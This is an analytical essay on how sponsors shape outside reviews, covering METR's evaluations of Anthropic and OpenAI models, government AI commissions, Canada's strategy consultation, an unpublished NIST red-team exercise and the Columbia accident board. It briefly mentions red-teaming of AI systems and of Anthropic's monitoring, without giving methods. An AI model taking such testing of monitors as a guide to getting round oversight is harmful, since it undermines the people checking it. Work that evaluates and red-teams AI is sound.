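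The new terms do better than the old ones on the opposite-finding test, because Anthropic could not have stopped METR from reporting that the risk was high. But the public would have had METR's warning without most of the evidence for it, and Anthropic could have disputed the warning while holding the documents. METR did publish an unwelcome judgment, that models Anthropic had in July had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

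Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Those examiners have legal powers and the bank cannot make them leave, but neither is true of METR's researchers. They also face the trade-off between independence and interaction that the Defense Science Board described.

### OpenAI's approval of test results

OpenAI has used similar powers over METR's tests of its models. METR's reports, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026, carried a notice that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text. METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk in the ways METR had examined. METR based this conclusion partly on OpenAI's answers to the list of assumptions that METR later adapted for Anthropic.

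Until October 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic could block publication, although the notice makes OpenAI's terms sound much stricter. The main difference is who approved the text. A lawyer can check it for trade secrets, but a communications department's job includes protecting the company's image, so needing its approval makes self-censorship more likely. The arrangement fails the release part of the opposite-finding test, even if OpenAI never rejected a critical sentence.

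In November 2025 OpenAI said its general policy is to review outside testers' publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and to offer testers payment that never depends on their results. Checking facts is reasonable, and METR's own reviews improved when Anthropic corrected or supplemented them. But a right to comment would be enough for that purpose, without a right to approve.

OpenAI agreed to a more open review of a narrower question. Before it released gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone could download and modify, in August 2025, it trained versions of the larger one to be as dangerous as possible to see what a malicious user might achieve. It asked METR and other outside experts to criticise its methods. OpenAI reported that the reviewers made 22 recommendations and that it acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. It clarified parts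 of its paper, ran new analyses and listed recommendations that it had not adopted. METR published its own summary on October 23, more than eleven weeks after the release.

OpenAI published advice that it had rejected, which gave readers grounds to criticize it. A sponsor looking only for an endorsement would have avoided that. But the experts reviewed the tests, not the decision to release the models. They could report that a test was poor, and OpenAI could still decide that the remaining evidence was good enough. The review passes the opposite-finding test on the quality of the methods but not on whether the release was safe.

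### Testing periods

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models for serious dangers, compared with several months in the past. One person who had tested GPT-4, released in 2023, said testers had six months and discovered some dangerous abilities only two months in. Some testers of the forthcoming model o3 had less than a week. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation, and that it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

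Automation could justify some of the reduction, since a computer can run thousands of standard questions overnight. It helps less with unfamiliar dangers, where someone first has to think of what to test. Finding no problems after a few days of such testing may mean little, as in the earlier search-time example.

Since then, outside reviewers have gained time mainly by working separately from product launches. METR's first three reviews of Anthropic took three to ten weeks, but they all concerned models that Anthropic had already released. A company can more easily give reviewers that much time when no launch depends on the result, so these reviews don't show that testers now get more time before a launch. A METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal security and monitoring, and found several new vulnerabilities. Researchers with continuous access can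 start work before a model is finished.

### Tests that need no permission

Once a model is public, evaluators can test it without asking the company. METR did this in 2025 with models that the Chinese company DeepSeek had published for anyone to download. DeepSeek had no say over the question, the testers, the timetable or the report, so the arrangement easily passes the opposite-finding test.

Such tests miss a lot, because outsiders usually cannot see how a company trained a model, how it monitors the model's work or what its own staff have noticed. They also come too late to prevent a release. But they make it harder for flaws in a company's own reports to go unchallenged. In the May review, for example, METR could reject Anthropic's argument and still assess the risk, because Opus 4.6 was on sale and METR had tested it independently.

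That check does not exist for models that a company uses only internally. Anthropic's August 2026 report also covered unreleased models, which no outsider could test without the company's consent. The company's control over access therefore matters most for its newest and probably most capable systems.

### How independent METR is

METR does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, so it has no fees to lose by reporting bad news. However, the companies have given it computing credits and free access to models, and it could lose that access. This would matter a great deal because METR's influence comes from knowing more than other outsiders.

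*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, September 2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic and too small, and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has. The article quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to decline an audit.

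The comparison with accountants is fair on personal ties, which METR still has even though it is candid about them. However, few people have the skills to check a risk report, and many of them have worked with or befriended people at the companies. Excluding them all could leave reviewers who had to believe whatever the company told them. A better rule would keep people with close ties off particular reviews and disclose the ties of those who remain. Gyges's strongest argument is about authority, because Anthropic's new terms last only as long as Anthropic continues to offer them.

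METR's agreement with all five of Anthropic's main conclusions is weak evidence of capture, because an honest reviewer would also have agreed if the risk really was low. In a hypothetical example, a reviewer has a 20% chance of being captured, a captured reviewer always agrees with the company, and an honest one agrees 90% of the time. Five agreements then raise the chance of capture only to about 30%, even if each counts as separate evidence. If the reviewer also published a finding that the company's evidence was inadequate, and an honest reviewer is five times as likely as a captured one to do that, the chance falls to about 8%.

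A company could tolerate such criticism because the final verdict is favourable, and in that case the factor of five is too large. With a factor of two, the chance would be about 17%, only slightly lower than at the start. METR has not yet had to tell the public that one of Anthropic's models poses a high risk, so nobody knows whether Anthropic would keep giving it access afterwards.

Anthropic is adding other reviewers, which could make it harder to suppress bad news by dropping one of them. It has named SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with others. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. Accenture announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to help large businesses adopt Claude, so Accenture earns money when Anthropic's products sell. Readers will need to know the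 terms of each review, including whether the reviewer has the same right to publish as METR.

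## Reviews and advisory bodies behind government AI strategies

Governments rarely commission a red team of an AI strategy under that name. They usually get outside opinion from commissions, task forces and public consultations, most of which help to write the strategy instead of challenging it. The sponsor controls these bodies' terms of reference, membership, deadlines and release of findings, as it would a red team's. It also benefits because people who have contributed to a plan have less reason to look for its flaws.

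An elected government is entitled to appoint advisers who share its aims. This becomes a problem when the government presents their advice as independent, or as what the public asked for, and readers cannot tell how much it had decided beforehand.

### Industry members on the US commission

In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence to review advances in AI and make recommendations to lawmakers and the president. Senior members of Congress from both parties appointed 12 of its 15 members, the Secretary of Defense appointed two, and the Secretary of Commerce appointed one.

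Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the commission. Four other members came from large technology companies: Andy Jassy of Amazon, Safra Catz of Oracle, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Moore of Google. If these five shared a view on some question and the other ten members were drawn at random from an evenly divided field, there would be about a 95% chance that at least three of the ten would agree with them, giving that view a majority of eight.

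The five had different interests on some questions. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle were competing for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, so their members might have offset one another's influence on anything that favoured one supplier. But all four companies stood to gain if the government bought more AI and computing power. The best argument for appointing such people is that their companies employed many of the country's leading AI researchers, and a commission without them would have known less.

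The public had little chance to judge how these members used their position. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a non-profit research group, complained that the commission worked largely in secret for its first year and opened none of its plenary or working group meetings to the public. EPIC's *Complaint for Injunctive, Mandamus, and Declaratory Relief* (2019), filed that September, asked a court to enforce both the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request an agency's records, and the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which the climate group later broke.

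The government argued that neither the Freedom of Information Act nor the Federal Advisory Committee Act applied to the commission. In *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Judge Trevor McFadden of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected the government's motion to dismiss the freedom-of-information claims. He ruled in June 2020, in *EPIC v. AI Commission* (2020), that a body that counts as an agency under the Freedom of Information Act can also be an advisory committee under the other law. He explained that the Freedom of Information Act covers documents that already exist, while the Federal Advisory Committee Act requires a committee to open its ongoing work without waiting for a request.

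The commission then announced its first public plenary meeting for July 20, 2020, according to EPIC (2020). It delivered its final report in March 2021, so the public could follow the plenary meetings for a little over seven months. Bloomberg Law's *Artificial Intelligence Commission Records Dispute Resolved* (2021) reports that the two sides settled in July 2021. EPIC called the case a great success, which is fair with regard to access, but the lawsuit was about meetings and records and did not change the commission's membership.

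The final report urged the government to raise its spending on non-military AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026. It opposed a worldwide ban on autonomous weapons but called on the United States to affirm that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Congress wrote many of the recommendations into later defence laws.

Congress got roughly what it had wanted at the start. The law that created the commission required it to consider how to advance the development of AI for national security, so members who thought the country should slow down would have had to argue against their own instructions. The commission's conclusions may have been right, and a panel with fewer executives might have reached them too. But because the mandate and the executives in a third of the seats both favored AI development, the commission's enthusiasm for AI is weak evidence that the enthusiasm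 was justified.

Disputes over access have continued. In September 2026 the non-profit Protect Democracy sued several agencies for records after President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI in June. Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) relies on the Freedom of Information Act, which McFadden described as backward-looking. Outsiders can use the Act to obtain documents about a policy, but usually too late to influence their contents.

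### How the red lines left the EU guidelines

The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up its High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence in June 2018. The group's two tasks were to write ethics guidelines and to recommend policies and investments (Smuha, 2019, *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*). It had 52 members and finished the guidelines in nine months.

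One member, the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, publicly attacked the result. In *Ethics washing made in Europe*, he recalls that he and Urs Bergmann, a machine learning expert at the online retailer Zalando, were assigned to draw up "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out. Their list included lethal autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens by the state. The group's chairman, a former Nokia executive, gently asked whether they could drop the word "non-negotiable". Many industry representatives, and others who wanted a positive vision, then insisted on removing the term "red lines" as well. By his account, three of the lines disappeared and the rest were weakened and relabelled "critical concerns".

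Metzinger (2019) had already raised the matter in slides he showed at the European Parliament on March 19, 2019, three weeks before the Commission presented the guidelines. He listed red lines among the things the guidelines should contain, but added that no non-negotiable ones were left. He also called the text "strongly industry-dominated".

A second member, Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, supported him. She told AlgorithmWatch, in *No red lines*, that industry participants were keen to play down the risks, and named Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the industry association DigitalEurope, as the person who made sure the term was removed. The article adds that a section on long-term risks, which Metzinger had helped write, also disappeared. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who had worked with Metzinger on some of the text, confirms in *The European Commission's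 Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (Haggstrom, 2019) that their efforts did not reach the final version, and shares his disappointment.

Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to AlgorithmWatch. On the day the guidelines were published, she called them a breakthrough in DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019) and credited "a very diverse multi-stakeholder group with members from all types of backgrounds". Her statement doesn't address the complaint about the red lines, but the group was more diverse than Team B or the five climate authors. Metzinger and Pachl were both members and could publicly criticise the result. Metzinger even conceded, in a passage reprinted as Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, that the compromise was "the best in the world on the subject", although he was not proud of it.

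His evidence points to a weakness in drafting by consensus more than to an order from the Commission. If each of 52 members had a 5% chance of objecting to a particular red line, and a single objection were enough to remove it, its chance of surviving would be 0.95^52, or about 7%. The real rule was looser, since members supported the overall framework without endorsing every statement. Still, in a large group that publishes a single text, a determined minority can remove a firm commitment much more easily than another minority can add one. The sponsor can predict this when it decides how many members to appoint, who chairs them and whether dissenters may publish their own opinion.

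The Commission had asked for ethics guidelines, which companies could follow or ignore. This also helped the side that wanted vaguer language, since some members may have thought that a ban belonged in legislation. Access Now, a digital rights group with a representative on the panel, later urged the Commission to recognise the need for red lines.

Some of the red lines later became law. In June 2019 the expert group published its second document, which recommended governing AI according to risk, as Agence Europe's *Expert group makes specific recommendations for ethical artificial intelligence* reports. The document also called for a ban on the mass scoring of individuals. The Commission's policy paper of February 2020 disappointed many members. In Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, two ethicists from the group complained that the Commission had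 failed to listen to its own experts. In 2021 the Commission proposed the AI Act, which became law in 2024 and prohibits social scoring and several other practices. The Act does not cover military uses, so it does not include Metzinger's red line on autonomous weapons.

The final policy was therefore stricter than the guidelines the Commission had asked for. The expert group deserves some credit, but so do the European Parliament and a new Commission president who had promised legislation. A reader of the 2019 guidelines alone would have underestimated the support for outright bans, including inside the group that wrote them.

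### Canada's thirty-day sprint

In September 2025 Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI, announced a task force to help him replace the country's national AI strategy. He gave its members 30 days to consult their networks and draft recommendations. The public could answer an online survey or send comments from October 1 to October 31. Solomon promised the new strategy by the end of the year.

*AI Strategy Task Force*, a page from the ministry responsible, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), lists 28 members under eight themes. The table's last column gives the number of members whose listed post is at a company or investment firm.

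| Theme | Members | From companies or investors |
|---|---|---|
| Research and talent | 4 | 1 |
| Adoption across industry and governments | 3 | 1 |
| Commercialization of AI | 3 | 3 |
| Scaling companies and attracting investment | 4 | 1 |
| Safe AI systems and public trust | 4 | 1 |
| Education and skills | 4 | 1 |
| Infrastructure | 3 | 2 |
| Security | 3 | 1 |

That makes 11 of 28, and several others led groups that represent or support technology businesses. The count is less lopsided than some critics suggested, but how the themes were divided matters too. Adoption, commercialization and scaling each had a group, while safety and public trust shared one. That group included Joelle Pineau of the AI company Cohere. BetaKit's *We read every submission from Canada's AI task force* quotes her as wanting to "aggressively tackle the negative public sentiment" about AI. No group had the job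 of asking whether faster adoption was the right goal.

Solomon defended the deadline as a cure for "committee-itis". In BetaKit's *Minister Evan Solomon reveals Canada's AI Task Force*, he argued that a short timetable would keep the policy from going out of date, and described the task force as balanced in "all sorts of ways". The economist Joel Blit told The Canadian Press, in an article carried by CKOM, that a 30-day timeline was almost unheard of, but he liked the urgency because Canada was not keeping up with the technology. He also thought the membership leaned towards industry.

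Others refused to take part. An open letter, BCCLA's *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject "National Sprint" on AI Strategy*, demanded a new deadline of February 2, 2026, a more representative task force and a survey without leading questions. In the survey, the government asked how to accelerate the safe adoption of AI and how to scale up Canadian companies, which assumes both are desirable. The letter also objected to Solomon's stated wish to move away from "over-indexing" on harm prevention. More than 160 organisations and individuals had signed by the end of October, and the number later reached 275.

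Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, also criticises the timetable in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, arguing that short deadlines favour people with time and resources over small businesses, voluntary groups and anyone with a full workload. She adds that the task force at first had no Black members. The government hurriedly added a law student after Black scholars protested.

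The critics set up their own consultation. ICLMG's *Civil Society Launches People's Consultation on AI* (2026) announced it on January 21, and it ran until March 23. A week later Cynthia Khoo, one of the organisers, emailed the submissions to the prime minister, and Marita (2026) passed her email on to fellow participants. Khoo wrote that these views had been missing from the official consultation, partly because the groups lacked the capacity to respond in time and partly because they were protesting. Such a boycott leaves the official record more favourable to the government than it would otherwise have been. The rival consultation resembled what the Defense Science Board called free red teaming, and like most such work it went to decision-makers who had not asked for it.

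### What the deadline achieved in Canada

The government published the consultation results in February 2026 and the strategy on June 4. The strategy came seven months after the consultation closed, so the critics' proposed deadline of February 2 would still have left four months to use the submissions. If Solomon expected in October to finish by December, he could not have foreseen the delay. But the delay removes the main justification for the short deadline, and he didn't reopen the consultation when his timetable slipped.

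The deadline did not keep criticism out, however. ISED's *Engagements on Canada's next AI strategy* (2026) reports over 11,300 participants and 64,600 responses to 26 questions. The survey asked mostly about growth, but when the Canadian technology news site BetaKit searched the responses for key terms, harms came up almost as often as economic benefits. *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation* reports language about harms in 34.6% of entries and about economic benefits in 35.6%. Productivity came up in 21% and environmental harm in 27%. A keyword count can't show whether someone who writes "ethics" is worried or dismissive, and people who answer government surveys are not typical of the public.

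The ministry used several language models to sort the answers into themes, and people checked the results. In its summary, the ministry reported what respondents "emphasized" but not how many of them had done so. When BetaKit asked how the ministry had weighted the responses, Solomon's office pointed to the published files and did not explain.

The summary also smoothed over disagreements among the experts. Geist (2026), in *An Illusion of Consensus*, compares it with the task force members' 32 reports. Some members wanted regulation quickly, and others warned that broad rules would slow adoption and hurt Canadian firms, but the government presented trust as a settled objective. The summary also softened blunt warnings about slow procurement and Canada's failure to turn research into business. Geist, another Ottawa law professor, had asked two AI tools to summarise the reports, so his comparison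 could contain errors. The ministry had published every expert's report in full, however, so he and his readers could check the summary against the originals, which most people who suspect a sponsor of softening a report cannot do.

Scassa gave the ministry credit for that and for releasing the raw survey data. Her reason for suspecting the consensus was nearly the opposite of Geist's. Respondents had called for "meaningful regulation" and "strict liability laws", but the conclusions mentioned certification, audits and AI literacy. She considered this a "rather convenient consensus" around what the government already planned.

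*Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Government of Canada, 2026) sets a target to raise the share of businesses that use AI from 12% to 60% by 2034. The government also hopes to help create up to 250,000 jobs by 2031, and promises $50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a certification scheme and new laws on privacy and online safety. *PM Carney government's AI strategy pledges thousands of jobs, lacks safety details* (Ha, 2026) criticised the strategy for saying little about how the government would protect Canadians from harm. In his foreword to the strategy, Solomon called it "exactly the pragmatic and prudent approach Canadians told us they wanted". The strategy also reports that 34% of Canadians think AI is good for society, 36% think it is harmful, and half regard it as a threat to humanity.

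On its main points, the strategy matched Solomon's original aim of faster adoption with lighter rules. Fasken's *Canada's National AI Strategy* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the government did not revive its earlier bill for a general AI law. The government did introduce a bill that would place duties on some AI chatbots, covering harmful content and users in crisis. The consultation may have contributed to that bill, but so may the news that OpenAI had flagged the ChatGPT account of the person responsible for a mass shooting in British Columbia. After that news emerged, earlier in 2026, Solomon pressed the company for stronger safety measures.

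The thirty-day deadline probably affected the strategy less than its critics feared, because the harms they cared about were already in the responses and the government set its priorities regardless. The choice of themes and the wording of the summary seem to have mattered more. The deadline mainly damaged the government's claim that the strategy reflected what Canadians had told it, since 275 signatories could say they had refused to take part.

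### A US red-team exercise without a published report

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, sponsored a red-team exercise in October 2024. Teams of researchers at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, spent two days attacking several AI systems, including one built on Meta's Llama model. WIRED reported in August 2025 that they had found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave, for instance by producing misinformation or leaking personal data. The teams also tested part of the government's AI policy by using NIST's framework for managing AI risks, and they found some of its categories too poorly defined to be useful.

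NIST never published the report. A participant confirms this in the blog post *unofficial publication* (2025), noting that the decision was made in January 2025, when President Trump took office. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that the agency wanted to avoid conflict with the incoming administration. A former NIST employee said publishing such studies had been "very difficult" even under President Biden, and compared the situation to the suppression of research on tobacco and climate change.

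NIST and the Department of Commerce declined to comment. An unfinished internal review could also have held up the report, but neither agency offered that explanation. If the sources are right, officials withheld the findings because they expected a future sponsor to dislike them, without needing an order from the new administration.

This case differs from the antidepressant trials, where publication depended on the result. NIST reportedly held back the report because of its subject and timing, so it might also have held back one that praised its framework. Withholding a report for those reasons deprives readers of information without pushing them towards one conclusion. Still, a company that used the framework in early 2025 could not learn which parts the testers had found unworkable.

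The new administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for similar testing and told NIST to remove terms such as "misinformation" from the framework, so the policy's wording changed more than its methods. NIST has since published *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, in which its AI centre discusses a later contest where participants attacked AI agents. That contest tested how well AI systems resist attack, which is a less delicate subject for the agency than the quality of its own guidance.

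### Two international bodies with many sponsors

Each of these four exercises answered to one government or, in the EU's case, one executive. Two international bodies spread the controls more widely.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the people | 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominate one adviser; a chair leads the writing | The Secretary-General recommends 40 experts and the General Assembly appoints them |
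| Who decides the text | The chair and the expert writers | The panel |
| What it may not do | Endorse a policy or a regulatory approach | Prescribe policy, set rules or enforce standards |
| Output in 2026 | Full report in February | Preliminary report in July |

The Safety Report grew out of a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) states that more than 100 experts contributed and had full discretion over the content. Its list of contributors specifies that the national nominees gave "technical feedback only". A government that dislikes a passage can therefore object through its nominee but cannot remove it. No country holds more than one of the 32 seats.

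That arrangement shifts power to the chair and to whoever appoints the chair. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* explains that the British government commissioned the report and that its secretariat is based in the UK AI Security Institute. The chair, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has warned for years that advanced AI could be catastrophic, and founded LawZero, which works on safer AI. If the choice of people has tilted the report, it has probably done so towards alarm. The large number of contributors is some protection, provided they do not all come from Bengio's side of the debate.

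The UN General Assembly established its scientific panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed the members the following February for three-year terms. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that the 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates and serve in a personal capacity. Choosing 40 people from a pool that large allows almost any balance of opinion, so the Secretary-General's shortlist mattered at least as much as the Assembly's vote. The Assembly could still reject the shortlist. New Kerala's *UN Launches Global AI Panel with 40 Experts* reports that the United States requested a recorded vote, which meant governments had to take a public position.

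The panel released its first findings on July 1, 2026, including a warning that safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities (United Nations, 2026). Its members accept responsibility for the content and publication of the *Preliminary Report* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), and commit to documenting scientific disagreements as well as consensus. Recording a disagreement addresses Metzinger's problem better than deleting the disputed sentence does.

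Both designs do well on the opposite-finding test when the question is scientific. Either body could have reported that the dangers were shrinking, and no single government could have stopped it. Avoiding recommendations also helps countries with very different policies to accept the same evidence, much as the Rumsfeld Commission won over members who opposed missile defence by saying nothing about it. Oweke, who formerly negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the UN panel will be useful only if it can balance independence, expertise and political legitimacy.

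Neither body can tell a government what is wrong with its plan. They can assess the evidence on AI and employment, but whether Canada should aim for 60% adoption by 2034 is a policy judgment. The distinction between evidence and policy is not always clear in practice. The Safety Report endorses no policy, yet IISD's summary says it recommends that developers layer several kinds of safeguard. A government that would rather not hear criticism can also welcome such a report and carry on, since the report doesn't refer to that government's strategy.

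International panels are also slow. The UN panel plans to issue short briefs between its annual reports, but its first comprehensive assessment is not due until 2027, at least six months after Canada settled its strategy.

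## Rules that limit a sponsor's control, and how well they work

Rules can limit each of the four controls, but most of these rules depend on the sponsor's cooperation. They work best when someone else can enforce them, or when outsiders can at least see that the sponsor has broken them.

### How the Columbia board rewrote its charter

On February 1, 2003, the space shuttle Columbia broke up over Texas, killing all seven astronauts. NASA, the US space agency, sponsored the investigation and was its main subject. *The Investigation* (Columbia Accident Investigation Board, 2003) describes how NASA's head, Sean O'Keefe, activated a standing board that morning under the agency's accident plan. Six of the eight voting members held their seats because of their government posts, such as chief of safety for the Air Force. O'Keefe could not pick these six for this investigation, but he did choose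 the chair, retired admiral Harold Gehman, and the member from NASA.

The board's charter was much less independent than its membership. Lawmakers were already worried about NASA's objectivity when the shuttle programme's manager, Ronald Dittemore, told reporters on February 5 that he did not believe foam from the fuel tank could have destroyed the shuttle. The shifting press coverage of the foam theory probably added to their concern, according to *Accident board takes over as single authority in probe* (Harwood, 2003). On February 6, members of the House Science Committee asked President Bush to broaden the board's mandate to include management and to have it report to him and Congress.

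NASA revised the charter that same day, but Bart Gordon, a senior Democrat on the committee, thought the changes fell short. His letter of February 7, reprinted in SpaceRef's *Gordon Says Columbia Commission Changes Short of Goal* (2003), listed the clauses that still tied the board to NASA. The table compares those clauses with the later text in SpaceRef's *Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) Charter* (2003).

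| Subject | Clauses Gordon objected to | Later charter |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures | NASA's policies | The board's own policies |
| Timetable | Set "in coordination with the NASA Administrator" | Set by the board |
| Support staff | NASA employees | The board may also use people from outside NASA |
| Final report | A task force drawn from NASA drafts it | The task force helps only as far as the board wishes |
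| Release | Follows NASA's policies | The board decides when and how |

Republicans joined the criticism at a hearing on February 12. The Los Angeles Times' *Columbia Panel Autonomy Avowed* reports that they wanted the board to have more than the 60 days NASA had allowed and to send its findings directly to the president and Congress. The committee's Republican chairman, Sherwood Boehlert, accepted that O'Keefe and Gehman sincerely meant the board to be independent, but insisted that "the charter's words need to match everyone's intent" (SpaceNews). O'Keefe signed the final version of the charter on February 18. It set no deadline and provided for immediate publication, according to Fox News' *Rules Governing Columbia Investigative Board Changed to Reflect Independence From NASA*.

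The board had pressed for changes of its own from the first week. It obtained a separate budget and records, the power to appoint more members, and the right to publish minority reports. It added five people, including the physicist Douglas Osheroff and the former astronaut Sally Ride, and moved its files off a database that NASA owned. On February 25 Gehman asked O'Keefe to remove from the investigation the managers who had prepared and run the flight, and O'Keefe reassigned several people.

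The extra time and the wider question both affected the findings. The original deadline would have fallen in early April, but the report came out in August. In July, engineers working for the board fired a piece of foam at a wing panel and tore a large hole in it, which removed most of the remaining doubt that foam could have done the damage. The board also examined NASA's history, budgets and culture, and concluded that management practices were "as much a cause of the accident as the foam", in a passage published by Spaceflight Now.

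The final arrangement passes the opposite-finding test, because the board could blame NASA's management and publish that conclusion without NASA's consent. By contrast, NASA's *Report of Apollo 204 Review Board* shows that the board reviewing the 1967 Apollo fire had to submit a report that the agency's head could keep secret. NASA did publish the report, but the board had no right to require publication.

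O'Keefe cooperated fully in rewriting the Columbia charter, though he would have found it hard to refuse. Seven people had died in public view, and both parties in Congress, which funded NASA, wanted the changes. A company that commissions a review of its safety policy rarely faces that kind of pressure.

### Draft mandates and the right to widen them

Most sponsors could publish the terms of reference in draft, so that critics can point out a missing subject or a loaded question before the work begins, as Gordon did for the Columbia board. A sponsor can still invite comments and ignore them. Publishing a short answer to each main objection makes that harder, because readers can judge the sponsor's reasons.

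A red team's right to widen its mandate helps it address problems that nobody foresaw. The sponsor can weaken this right by leaving the deadline and budget unchanged, so that the team lacks the time or money to use it.

The team can also misuse the right to add questions. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that the president's advisory board and the Director of Central Intelligence had agreed that Team B would produce alternatives to parts of the 1976 estimate, but that the team spent much of its effort criticising much older estimates. The committee's rule was that policymakers should "define the questions, not the answers". A sponsor can reduce the danger of misuse by requiring the team to answer the original question before it adds another.

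### Choosing members by agreement or by lot

When two sides disagree, each can appoint some of the members. Commercial arbitration often works this way, with each party naming one arbitrator and those two, or an outside institution, choosing the chair. Appointees tend to side with the party that chose them. In a 2010 study of 150 investment disputes, the arbitrator Albert Jan van den Berg found 34 dissenting opinions, nearly all from the arbitrator the losing side had appointed. The chair's vote therefore often settles the case, which gives candidates for chair a reason to avoid strong opinions. Appointment by opposing sides also doesn't guarantee balance. Congressional leaders of both parties nominated members of the Rumsfeld Commission, but in unequal numbers.

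Random selection prevents the sponsor from favouring particular people, but chance can still produce a lopsided panel. If a large pool is evenly split between two views, a panel of seven drawn at random will divide 7–0 or 6–1 about one time in eight. Drawing three people from each camp and letting those six choose a chair avoids this, if someone can fairly decide who belongs to which camp.

A sponsor can best get around a random draw by controlling who qualifies for it. Letting each side strike names may make a skewed list more skewed. Suppose 14 of the 20 people on a list lean towards the sponsor and six towards its critics, and each side may strike six. The critics remove six of the 14, the sponsor removes all six of the others, and the eight remaining candidates all lean towards the sponsor. If the list had started with ten on each side, four would remain on each. An independent body should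 therefore draw up the list.

Adversarial collaboration goes further by having opponents design the inquiry together, agree in advance on what evidence would count, and write up the results jointly. The Forecasting Research Institute tried a version of this in 2023 with two groups who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. After eight weeks, the worried group's median estimate had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.1% to 0.12%. The method helped to identify which future developments would change each side's mind, but it did not bring agreement and would be of little use to a sponsor who needs a decision within a month.

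### Guaranteed access and more time

A promise of "full access" is of little use if the organisation under review decides which documents are relevant. The Columbia board had a better system. Its investigators sent NASA more than 600 written requests, each signed by a board member and tracked in a database. When NASA answered, that member either accepted the response or sent the request back. The board also had its own technical team, which could repeat NASA's tests.

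A reluctant organisation can still answer slowly, or hide the important page among thousands of others. Private interviews help, because employees can tell reviewers what to ask for. The Columbia board promised witnesses confidentiality and did not put them under oath, because it believed people would otherwise hide mistakes for fear of losing their jobs. The drawback was that the public could not read those statements.

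A right to more time matters most when the first deadline is short. In the earlier search example, 20 more days would raise the chance that a five-day review finds an existing flaw from 22% to 71%. But reviewers who can keep extending their work may never finish, and a sponsor can publish a decision before they do. Allowing one extension of fixed length, and holding the decision until it ends, would limit both problems.

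### Announcements, redaction logs and minority reports

If a sponsor announces a review and its publication date at the start, outsiders can tell when the report is missing. But the sponsor can keep postponing the date, so it is safer to let the reviewers publish the report themselves. The Columbia board decided to give its report to Congress, the White House, NASA, the public and the astronauts' families at the same time, so that NASA would have no head start in shaping the public's first impression.

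A redaction log lists each cut, its length and the reason for it. METR has gone further by grading some of Anthropic's cuts. A log omits evidence that was never put in the report, so the reviewers should also list any requests the organisation refused.

The right to publish a minority report protects members whom the majority would otherwise overrule or wear down. Duane Deal, an Air Force general on the Columbia board, used this right in October 2003 to publish a supplement with further recommendations. But dissent can be so common that readers learn little from its presence alone. If each of seven members has an independent 20% chance of writing a dissent, at least one will do so 79% of the time. Readers therefore have to look at the dissenter's reasons before treating a dissent as a warning.

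### The UK's Inquiries Act 2005

The *Inquiries Act 2005*, Britain's general law for inquiries into matters of public concern, gives the minister who sets up an inquiry a share in all four controls, even if the inquiry concerns that minister's own department. The table describes the Act as Parliament originally passed it.

| Control | What the minister may do | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Set the terms of reference, and amend them if the public interest requires | Must consult the chair and inform Parliament |
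| Membership | Appoint the chair and all other members | Must consider expertise and, for a panel, balance; may not normally appoint anyone with a direct interest |
| Conduct | Suspend or end the inquiry; restrict attendance and disclosure of evidence | Must consult the chair before suspending or ending it, and give Parliament the reasons as soon as practicable; restrictions need a legal or public-interest reason |
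| Release | Publish the report and withhold passages | Must publish in full except where the law or the public interest requires a cut |

The Act also lets the chair decide the procedure and order people to give evidence and produce documents. Anyone who deliberately conceals a relevant document commits a crime. The panel may make recommendations even if the minister did not ask for any, and if its members disagree, the report must reasonably reflect their disagreement. The minister can hand responsibility for publication to the chair. But the panel may use its powers only within the terms of reference, so it cannot investigate a subject that the minister leaves out of them.

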